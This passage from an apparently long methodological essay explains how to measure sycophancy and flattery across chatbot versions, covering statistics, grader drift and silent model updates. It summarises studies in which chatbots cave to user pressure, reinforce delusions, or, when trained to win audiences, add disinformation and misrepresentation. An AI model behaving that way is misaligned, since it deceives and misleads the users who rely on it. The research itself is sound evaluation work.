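The unexposed developer's rate fell by 5 points without the shift, perhaps because all developers were getting better data. If the exposed developer's rate would also have fallen by 5 points without the shift, it would have been 35%. It was 25%, so the estimated effect of the shift is −10 points.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method's assumptions. The first is parallel trends, which means that without the shift, both rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The second is that the shift had no effect before it took place. The method also assumes that the shift didn't affect the unexposed developer.

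Researchers often test for parallel trends by checking whether the two rates moved together before the shift. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often miss real differences, especially with little data. An alternative they describe is to assume that the trends diverged no more after the shift than they ever had before it. If the two developers' changes had previously differed by up to 4 points, the effect in the example would lie between −14 and −6, before allowing for noise.

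Researchers can also compare places. *Beyond Code* compared Italian users with users in France or Portugal, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Change.org's region-by-region introduction of an AI writing tool. This method works for shifts in access or system prompts, but not for a change in the reward signal if every region gets the same weights.

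The estimate of −10 points is the effect after one release. Trait A in the two-type model declined only gradually once its reward ended, so a small first effect doesn't mean that the reward was unimportant. The estimate also doesn't explain why a quarter of the answers are still flattering.

### Three checks on the estimate

A placebo trait is one that the incentive shift should not affect but other changes in training could. An example might be how often the model writes small numbers as words. If that rate falls from 30% to 28% for the exposed developer and from 31% to 29% for the unexposed developer, the placebo estimate is zero, as expected. If the estimate were −8, something else in the release had probably changed the model's style, and the −10 for flattery would be much less convincing. A trait that hardly ever changes makes a poor placebo because its estimate would be near zero even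 if other changes in training had affected the model's style.

The second check is whether a bigger shift has a bigger effect. *Assessing the impact of prescribed medicines on health outcomes*, a review of ways to measure the effects of medicines on whole populations, rates regression studies as strongest when they can demonstrate such a dose-response relationship. Suppose a third developer halves the weight of users' ratings and its flattery falls by 9 points, which gives an estimate of −4. That fits well with the −10 for the developer that dropped the ratings completely. The effects don't have to be proportional to the shifts. For trait A, halving the reward had less than a quarter of the eventual effect of removing it.

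The most persuasive check is for the developer to reverse the shift. Suppose the exposed developer reintroduces users' ratings in its next model, and flattery rises from 25% to 33% while the unexposed developer's rate falls from 33% to 31%. The estimate is now +10 percentage points. Any other cause would have to have appeared when the ratings were removed and disappeared when they returned. If the trait stays low, the result is harder to interpret. The first fall may have had another cause, or the developer may have cleaned up its training data in the meantime.

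### What can go wrong

When a developer bundles several changes into one release, a difference-in-differences estimate gives the effect of the whole bundle, however good the comparison. Placebo traits can reveal the bundling, because new data or a new base model is likely to change many traits at once, but they can't show which change reduced flattery.

The timing of a shift can also mislead. Companies tend to act when a trait has become embarrassing, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody acts (regression to the mean). Suppose the exposed developer's four earlier releases had flattery rates of 33%, 36%, 34% and 37%, averaging 35%, and it acted when the fifth reached 40%. If the differences between releases were random, the next rate would have been about 35% without any action, or 30% after the general fall of 5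 points. The effect of the shift would then be −5 points, half the original estimate.

The unexposed developer doesn't correct for this, because nobody selected it at its peak. A longer history helps, especially if it contains earlier peaks that subsided without intervention. Comparing with unexposed developers whose rates were equally high at the time also helps. Retesting the old model on fresh prompts will show whether the peak was due to measurement error, but not whether that release was an outlier.

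The unexposed developer may also train on the exposed developer's answers, in which case its model will pick up some of the decline. If copying caused 2 of its 5 points, the general improvement was only 3 points and the true effect was −12. One sign of copying would be that the comparison model's flattery falls one release later than the exposed model's, and that the comparison model picks up other features of the exposed model's style at the same time. A developer that doesn't train on those answers is a better comparison, if anyone can establish that it doesn't.

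Shared preference data can also make developers' rates rise and fall together. Alvarez and Ferman (2020) study such correlated fluctuations in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*. They find that some existing methods still work in large samples with a single exposed unit if the correlations are weak, but may fail with more than one exposed unit. These methods do not fix a comparison that the shift itself has affected.

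### Why more prompts don't make up for too few developers

Flattery changes from one release to the next for reasons other than the incentive shift, such as a new data supplier or a different mix of tasks. Running thousands of prompts is inexpensive and makes the resulting rates look very precise, but every answer from the new model shares those other changes, so more answers can't average them away.

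Suppose such changes have a standard deviation of 5 points for each developer and are independent of each other. If researchers estimate each of the four rates in the example from n separate prompts, the standard error of the estimated effect, in points, is

√(2 × 5² + 8,842/n)

The first term comes from the two developers. The second is the sampling noise in the four rates, where 8,842 is the sum of rate × (100 − rate) across those rates.

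| Prompts per rate | Standard error from prompts alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

With 10,000 prompts, an analyst who ignored the first term would report an effect more than ten standard errors from zero. When both terms are included, the estimated effect of −10 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. As *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) describes, the analyst has precisely measured the sum of the shift's effect and the difference between the two units' own shocks.

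The 5 points were an assumption, and the example has no data to check it. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019) explains that comparing two countries, one with a reform and one without, leaves no degrees of freedom to estimate how much such shocks vary.

Adding unexposed developers is not enough if the analysis stays the same. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with 100 unexposed units and no effect, then applied a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. It gave false alarms 84% of the time with one exposed unit and 15% of the time with five. The test estimates the noise among exposed units from how far they lie from their own average. A single unit is equal to its own average, so the test treats it as free of noise.

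Another approach is to ask how often unexposed developers change as much as the exposed one did. This assumes all of them fluctuate in the same way. Even then, with one exposed developer and N unexposed ones, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme) can't go below 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 when there is only one unexposed developer. Alvarez and colleagues put the minimum for a 5% test at 20 unexposed units, and it would be hard to find 20 independent makers of leading chatbots.

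A researcher can also compare the latest change with the exposed developer's own earlier changes, if those were typical of what would have happened next without the incentive shift. With five earlier changes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. If several developers were exposed, the researcher can use tests that don't require exposed and unexposed developers to fluctuate alike. One such test measures how unusual the average effect is by flipping the signs of the individual developers' effects, but it needs at least six exposed developers to reach the 5% level.

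Even a study with groups that are large for this field can detect only large effects. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) considers a best case for research on American state laws, in which 25 states are chosen at random to get a policy and the other 25 go without it. A standard calculation shows that such a study can reliably detect only effects above 0.8 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They put 116 harmful requests, half of them political, to four Chinese and four American models. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, and the gap was 18.4 points wider for political requests. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese, and 17 of them would have produced a difference at least that large, which gives a p-value of 0.243. More requests would have made the measurement of each model more precise,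 but wouldn't have increased the number of models. Liu and colleagues also caution that a model's country of origin bundles its legal environment with its training data, architecture and alignment choices, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of Chinese law.

### A controlled counterpart

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using small models and changing the reward themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages and chose one.

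In one method, El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harmful traits. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful trait | Before | After |
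|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that the harmful traits they checked increased in nine of ten cases across both methods. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model claimed the product was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. The one case without an increase was Llama on social media, where the model became more popular and more accurate. Many of the changes are small in absolute terms. The abstract's "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also sets Llama's gain in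 the election task beside increases in harm that came from Qwen.

El and Zou also tested whether real people agreed with the simulated audience. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

Each trained model started from the same weights as its baseline, so a new data supplier or a rival's outputs can't explain the difference between them. No natural experiment with commercial chatbots offers this control. But El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might have come from training on the model's own messages, regardless of which ones the audience preferred. A version trained on randomly chosen messages would have tested this. They also averaged three runs of the check for harmful traits, which accounts for variation in the grading but not for variation between training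 runs.

The experiment only added a reward, so it can't show whether the disinformation would have faded once that reward was removed. Commercial developers do remove rewards, and their models are much larger, learn from several rewards at once, and answer real users. Their releases can show whether a trait persists under those conditions, if researchers date the shift correctly and find enough developers to compare.

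## Measuring a trait across model versions

A fair comparison of model versions keeps everything the same except the model. Otherwise, if a chatbot flatters users in 40% of its answers in May and 25% in October, the drop could come from a change in the model, different prompts, access through a different service or stricter grading.

### The procedure

Researchers start by defining the trait so that two people who grade the same answers separately usually agree. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive judgement of the user's qualities, efforts or work. Calling a user's idea brilliant counts, but saying you understand how the user feels doesn't.

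The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement can be high. Two raters who each flag 20% of answers at random will agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If real raters with the same flagging rates agree on 80%, their kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants agreed more on whether a chatbot's reply referred the user to outside help (kappa = 0.73) than on whether it was sycophantic (kappa = 0.195). The instructions defined sycophancy as overt praise or sycophancy, so the research assistants had to decide what the word meant.

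The next step is to settle on the prompts before seeing how any version answers them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on new mental health tests that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly. Tests like this favour the newer model. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test containing only the old version's failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better.

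For every run, researchers record the date, the exact model name, the service, the system prompt and settings such as thinking time. The name alone isn't enough, because a company can change a model's settings or system prompt without renaming it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company did this with two models in January 2026. It shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time and accidentally shortened a separate "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. It also rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality.

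Some model names are supposed to refer to different models over time. In OpenAI's API, which lets software send prompts directly to a model, "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to "chat-latest" on 6 August 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. A name that includes a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is supposed to always refer to the same version.

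Researchers then sample several answers to each prompt, because a model may flatter in one answer and not in the next. They remove model names, shuffle the answers and grade them without knowing which version wrote them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the assistants who tested the ChatGPT app pasted in the messages themselves and graded each reply as it arrived, so they could see which version they were grading. The main results held when GPT-5 graded the same conversations, which makes bias in the assistants' grades less of a concern.

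The last step is to save all the outputs and regrade the old ones whenever the grader changes. Suppose the May grader found flattery in 40% of the May answers, but the October grader finds it in 34% of the same answers. The model's rate then fell by 9 points, from 34% to 25%, and the other 6 points of the apparent drop came from the change in grader. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its measurement tools keep evolving.

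### Several traits under one label

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) began with nine possible facets of sycophancy, including hedging and excitement. Most tests measure one of four things:

| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | States an opinion or claim | The model repeats it, but answers differently when the user states no view |
| Giving way | Disputes a correct answer | The model abandons the answer |
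| Flattery | Shares work or reasoning | The model praises it more than it deserves |
| Validating delusions | Describes a delusional belief | The model treats it as true or adds to it |

A model can agree with a false claim because it lacks the knowledge to reject it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore tests agreement only on questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral.

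How often a model gives way depends heavily on how hard the user pushes. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the judgements, and telling the model it was wrong changed 15.5% to 34%. On average, 19.4% of judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. The exact rates are uncertain, because changes of that size should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points from a single-turn test.

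The length of the argument matters too. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false factual assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra asserted the falsehood in 25% of cases within five turns and 65% within 25. (Both figures include the 2% of cases where its first answer was already wrong.) On questions that assumed a stereotype, it gave way in no cases within five turns and in 20% within 25, so a five-turn test would have missed the trait on those questions.

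Whether praise is flattery depends on context, because praise that suits a child who has added 5 and 5 would be absurd for a mathematics professor. Vennemeyer and colleagues estimate how much praise a user's contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's likely ability, and count only the excess. In pairs where people had judged one response excessive and the other acceptable, this method ranked the excessive one higher 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a general-purpose judge. They found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its responses about chemistry, so a prompt set with more chemistry would make the same model look less flattering.

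*LLM Spirals of Delusion* includes a test of whether chatbots reinforce a user's delusions. The researchers took 14 opening messages from an earlier benchmark, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and secret signals in everyday noise, and instructed another model, Kimi K2, to play an impressionable user for 20 turns. For each reply, graders rated every instance of eight behaviours from 1 to 3 and added up the ratings for each behaviour. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 scored 84% lower than GPT-4o for escalating the drama, 70% lower for reinforcing delusions and 53% lower for sycophancy, which here meant mostly praise. Its score for pushing back against the user rose from 0.31 to 0.44 per turn, but this difference could be due to chance.

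Changing incentives can therefore affect one of these traits a lot and another hardly at all. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and that the same fix may not work for both. If a developer stops training on users' thumbs-up ratings, researchers should name the trait they expect to decrease and report the others separately.

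### Three sources of outputs

Fixed test prompts make versions easiest to compare, because every version gets the same input. But real users may ask quite different things, and most researchers send test prompts through the API, while most people use an app. The app can add a system prompt, filters and memory, or pass a sensitive conversation to another model. The average scores per turn in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* show how much the choice can matter:

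| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

A researcher who used only the API would conclude that protective behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting help, had increased seventeenfold between the two models, but in the app they increased by about a third. OpenAI's documentation describes these API models as the ones in ChatGPT, but the layers around the models could produce this gap even if the weights are identical.

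Public conversation logs contain real requests. Some research groups collect them by offering free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish the chats. People who accept may differ from other users, and they may avoid private subjects. The mix of requests also changes over time, so flattery in the logs can fall just because more people are asking about code. Researchers can replay old opening messages to a new version, but the user's later messages were replies to the old version and may no longer make sense.

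Production traffic, the conversations people have with a product, shows how often a trait occurs in use. But normally only the developer can see it, so outsiders can't check the figures, and the users and their requests change over time. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced inadequate responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in production. On its hard test set, failures fell from 73% to 7% of responses, a reduction of about 90%. Both figures may be right, since the company chose the test cases for their difficulty, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

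### When results change but the name doesn't

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-5's API results reversed between tests in mid-August and early October 2025. In August, its score for harmful behaviours was roughly ten times its score for protective ones. In October, the protective score was higher, by a similar factor when GPT-5 did the grading but by a factor of only 2.6 when research assistants did.

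The paper uses the reversal to call for more openness about model updates. But OpenAI had announced on 3 October that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. The last two match de-escalation and referral to help, two of the four protective behaviours in the study. The researchers used the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which is updated to match the version in ChatGPT. The retraining is therefore the most likely cause of the reversal, provided the new version had reached the API by the second test. Someone who had dated an incentive shift to September and looked only at the model's name could easily have attributed the change to that shift.

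In a second case, the model served as a grader. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied how a grader's preferences shape an agent that learns from its verdicts. The agent could answer in 11 ways, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline, and a win made the agent more likely to use that approach again. Liu then checked whether practising on text tasks first changed the agent's final mix of approaches on visual tasks. A coefficient of 0 means the practice made no difference.

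In May 2026, the coefficient averaged 1.176 over eight runs and ranged from 0.738 to 1.741. In June, Liu repeated the test with the same protocol and the same dated version name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model.

The exact zeros make a technical failure at least as plausible as an update to GPT-4o. The agent picked its approaches at random, so even a grader without preferences should have left small differences between the two mixes. They would be identical if the grader's verdicts never reached the agent, for instance because the requests failed and the software carried on. In another GPT-4o experiment in the paper, the agent's preferences stayed exactly equal and its accuracy was 0%. Liu discarded that result as a data artefact. An update to GPT-4o also can't explain the zeros in 25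 of 30 runs with a Qwen model as grader.

Both GPT-4o batches also went through a proxy, an outside service that forwards requests to the model. The proxy could have switched models. On 27 June, Liu tested the same version name through a different service and again found strong effects, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 in two sets of five runs. If OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to change it back within weeks. Liu describes a test on that date as a replication through the official API, but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted one.

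The difference between May and June is far too large to be chance (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't rule out a fault that affected every June run. Saved replies and error messages would have helped Liu check for one, as would a few comparisons with an obvious winner in every batch. The best check would have been to give May's answers to the June grader. If it had reversed its verdicts on the same answers, Liu would have known that the grader had changed, but would still have needed OpenAI's own API to tell whether OpenAI had updated the model or the proxy had switched to a different one.

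### How many prompts a comparison needs

A common formula for the number of independent prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two trait rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical versions would appear to differ in 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For rates of 20% and 15%, n is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

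| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
| 20% and 18% | about 6,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some prompts tend to elicit flattery from any model. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, about 450 shared prompts are enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 15%.

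Grading errors increase the number of prompts needed to detect a change. If a grader catches 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true fall in flattery from 20% to 15% would be measured as a fall from 20% to about 16%. Detecting this smaller fall would take about 1,650 prompts per version, instead of the 900 needed without grading errors.

It is tempting to write 100 prompts and sample nine answers to each. But answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If a prompt nearly always produces flattery, the ninth answer adds almost nothing to the first. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the total is worth only

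total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, the 900 answers are worth 180, and the study has only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 15%. Even unlimited sampling from those 100 prompts would be worth no more than 200 independent answers. Extra samples are more useful if the researchers care only about those particular prompts, but usually they want to know about flattery in general.

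Turns within a conversation have the same problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* has 280 chatbot replies for each combination of model and interface, but calculates its margins of error from the 14 conversations.

### Rare traits

If a model uses a favourite word in one answer in a thousand, a test with 900 prompts has a 41% chance of missing it. When a word doesn't appear in n independent answers, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so 900 answers without it rule out only rates above about 0.33%.

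A computer can search millions of answers for a word, so no grader is needed. Counting answers that contain the word is better than counting every occurrence, since a single fantasy story might mention goblins thirty times. Researchers should separately count conversations in which the user mentioned goblins first. They also need to choose the word before they test it. If they compare 10,000 words across two identical versions at the 5% level, about 500 will seem to have changed. They can use one half of the data to find candidate words and the other half to test them.

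Researchers can also use prompts that make the word more likely, such as requests for playful metaphors. If these raise its rate from 0.1% to 5%, the test requires far fewer prompts, but the result applies only to requests of that kind.

Rare traits that need a grader are harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. A grader that caught 99 of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,100 messages, 91% of them by mistake. If the real cases then halved, flagged messages would fall by less than 5%. People therefore have to check a sample of the flagged messages from each period to estimate how many real cases there were.

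## Testing whether a trait returns without reward

A trait may persist after its reward ends because of a learning bias or faithful copying. To find out which, researchers have to make the trait rare and see whether it comes back.

### The push-down-and-retrain test

Researchers first remove every reward they can find for the trait. They train the model until the trait is rare, then continue training it on neutral data, which neither contains nor rewards the trait, checking at regular intervals how often the trait appears. The trait should stay rare if only copying kept it common, but return if a learning bias produces it.

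The neutral data should otherwise resemble the developer's usual training data. For flattery, they could be ordinary chat transcripts with the flattering answers removed. A researcher who trained only on maths solutions might leave out whatever leads models to flatter users, such as a friendly tone that the models exaggerate into praise, and wrongly conclude that there was no bias.

A trait can also return because earlier training left a trace in the weights. Pushing a trait down may only cover it up, and further training on almost anything may wear the cover away. To detect this, researchers can give the same neutral training to two other copies of the model, one that still has the trait and one from before the developer ever rewarded it. These invented flattery rates show what each explanation predicts:

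| Copy of the model | Before neutral training | After, if data and method produce flattery | After, if only copying sustained it | After, if old training left a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, then pushed down | 5% | 29% | 5% | 25% |
| Rewarded, not pushed down | 40% | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Never rewarded | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

If a learning bias is responsible, meaning that the data and method themselves produce flattery, all three copies approach about 30%, from above or below. If a trace of the earlier reward is responsible, the pushed-down copy recovers but the never-rewarded copy stays at 10%. A developer could remove a trace by restarting from weights saved before the reward, but with a learning bias the restarted model would come to flatter too.

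All three copies share a base model, so a quirk of that model could affect all of them. Researchers therefore repeat the test in a lineage that shares neither weights nor training data with the first. If flattery returns there too, the cause is probably something common to both, such as the training method or the way people write. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the first lineage's weights or training data, which may include old chatbot answers.

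### Transmission chains

The full test requires access to a model's weights, but a simpler experiment can be run with prompts alone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a language model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the result to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. Each generation has only one text, so selection between texts can't explain any change.

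The experiment used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. There were five chains for each combination, or 1,800 in total. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

To estimate where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues compared each text's final value with its initial value and fitted a straight line:

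final value = I + s × initial value

Suppose I is 0.42 and s is 0.4 for some property. A text that starts at 0.10 ends at 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46, and one that starts at 0.90 ends at 0.78. If each of these final texts then starts a new chain, the line predicts 0.60 and 0.73, and after another chain 0.66 and 0.71. Both are approaching the value that the line leaves unchanged:

fixed point = I / (1 − s) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70

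Perez and colleagues call this point the attractor's position and define its strength as 1 − s, here 0.6, so each chain removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.70. With a strength of 1, every text would end at the same value wherever it started, while the initial differences would barely shrink if the strength were near 0. The two-type model without a reward has the same form, with I = u and s = 1 − u − v, but each step in that model is a single generation rather than a whole chain.

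Looser instructions led to stronger attraction. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and in most chains it soon fell to almost zero. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

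Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation but much more toxic after nine.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had a fixed point, but this is weaker evidence of attraction than it sounds, because any line with a slope between −1 and 1 has a fixed point that repeated steps approach. Random error in scoring the initial texts also flattens the fitted slope, which makes attraction look stronger. A line also can't represent two attractors. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so a single fixed point could lie between them, at a value few texts have.

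As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the fixed points from only the first 10 generations and compared the predictions with the texts after 50. They judged the match good by eye but don't report a numerical error. An earlier experiment gives a reason for caution about short chains. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), one chain's stories stayed in the same region of meaning from generation 14 to generation 41 and then moved on, so someone who stopped at generation 40 would have thought the chain had settled.

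The more serious limit is that a model's weights never change during a chain. The chain shows a bias in producing text, but that bias may come from an old reward. If a developer had rewarded politeness for years, its model would tone down rude texts at every step, and toxicity would have a strong attractor near zero even if the reward were the only cause. This seems to happen to some extent, since the attraction towards low toxicity appeared stronger in the fine-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B than in their base models. To find out whether training would regenerate a trait, researchers have to train a model.

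### Reversion after fine-tuning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to go back to the behaviour they had after pretraining, and attributes this to the relative size of the datasets. In the paper's mathematical model, a little new training worsens a model's fit to each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

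In one experiment, researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained the saved versions on each other's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

Another experiment was closer to a push-down test. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positive text at first, but their scores fell faster once negative training began, and they ended up lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The scores dropped quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of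 TinyLlama trained on more pretraining text.

But training on negative reviews teaches the behaviour whose return the researchers want to measure. A model that was only learning to write negative reviews might also change quickly at first and then level off.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to a neutral test. They trained two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them on Alpaca-cleaned, a general collection of instructions and answers. The models became less safe although the new data had nothing to do with safety. Starting from the same level of safety, models that had learned one fixed refusal lost it faster than models that had learned refusals in many styles. How well a trait stays suppressed may therefore depend on how varied the data used to suppress it was.

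Even this training may not have been neutral. Alpaca-cleaned mostly shows an assistant doing what the user asks, which could teach a model to comply with harmful requests too. All the models had also had a round of Alpaca training before they were trained to refuse, so the later round repeated earlier training.

Huang and colleagues also found reversion in the opposite direction. Models trained to give harmful advice became mostly harmless again after a few steps of training on good advice. This supports the idea that models return to their earlier behaviour, whatever it was, rather than generally drifting towards bad behaviour.

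The return seems incomplete, however. Huang and colleagues reversed each model's training until its behaviour was back to baseline, then checked how well it predicted the texts from its first round of fine-tuning. Before any of this training, one Gemma model gave each word or word fragment in the safe answers a typical probability of about 25%. After the reversal, the figure was 32% if the first round had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Some of the increase may come from the reversal training, which used the same prompts, but the difference between 32% and 35% suggests a trace of the first round. Models with a longer first round also relearned the old behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues consider these traces compatible with Ji and colleagues' account, although a pull towards pretraining behaviour wouldn't explain them by itself.

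A suppressed trait might return because later training reactivates a trace left by the earlier reward. The best safeguard is to test a copy of the model saved before it was rewarded for the trait, since that copy can't contain such a trace.

The choice of neutral examples also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' theory to individual training examples and finds that those furthest from the model's own predictions cause the most reversion. A few unusual transcripts could account for most of a trait's return, so researchers should repeat the test with several neutral datasets.

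All these experiments used small models and supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

If models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, sycophancy will return only where the pretrained model was already sycophantic. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) looked for sycophancy in 741 checkpoints (saved versions), 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open model lineages.

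In each trial, the model reads a short first-person story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same verdict. The user then states the opposite opinion, and the researchers measure how likely the model is to switch. They subtract how often it switches after a neutral remark, because models often change their verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B switched 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

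In most lineages, models gave way to users before post-training began. For OLMo-3 7B, user pressure raised the chance of a switch by 24 percentage points at the end of the first training stage, and by 59 points 2,000 steps later, after the developer added data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from its earliest public checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B showed little of the trait until supervised fine-tuning, which raised its score from 10 points to 27. Post-training as a whole increased the trait in some lineages and reduced it in others, with a median absolute change of 11 points.

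A model can defer to users before anyone has rewarded it for pleasing them. This is consistent with a learning bias, but also with the model copying existing chatbots, whose answers may be in a base model's instruction data.

Huang and Cai also examined which questions each model gave in to pressure on. They measured how much an earlier checkpoint's pattern improves predictions of the released model's pattern, compared with using only the checkpoint's answers without pressure. A score of 1 means the pattern removes all the remaining error, and 0 means it adds nothing. The table shows scores for six released models on the moral stories when users state an opinion. A sibling is a model with the same base but different post-training.

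| Source of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.15 at most |
| The best sibling | 0.44 at most |
| The model's own checkpoint after preference training | 0.85 to 0.98 |

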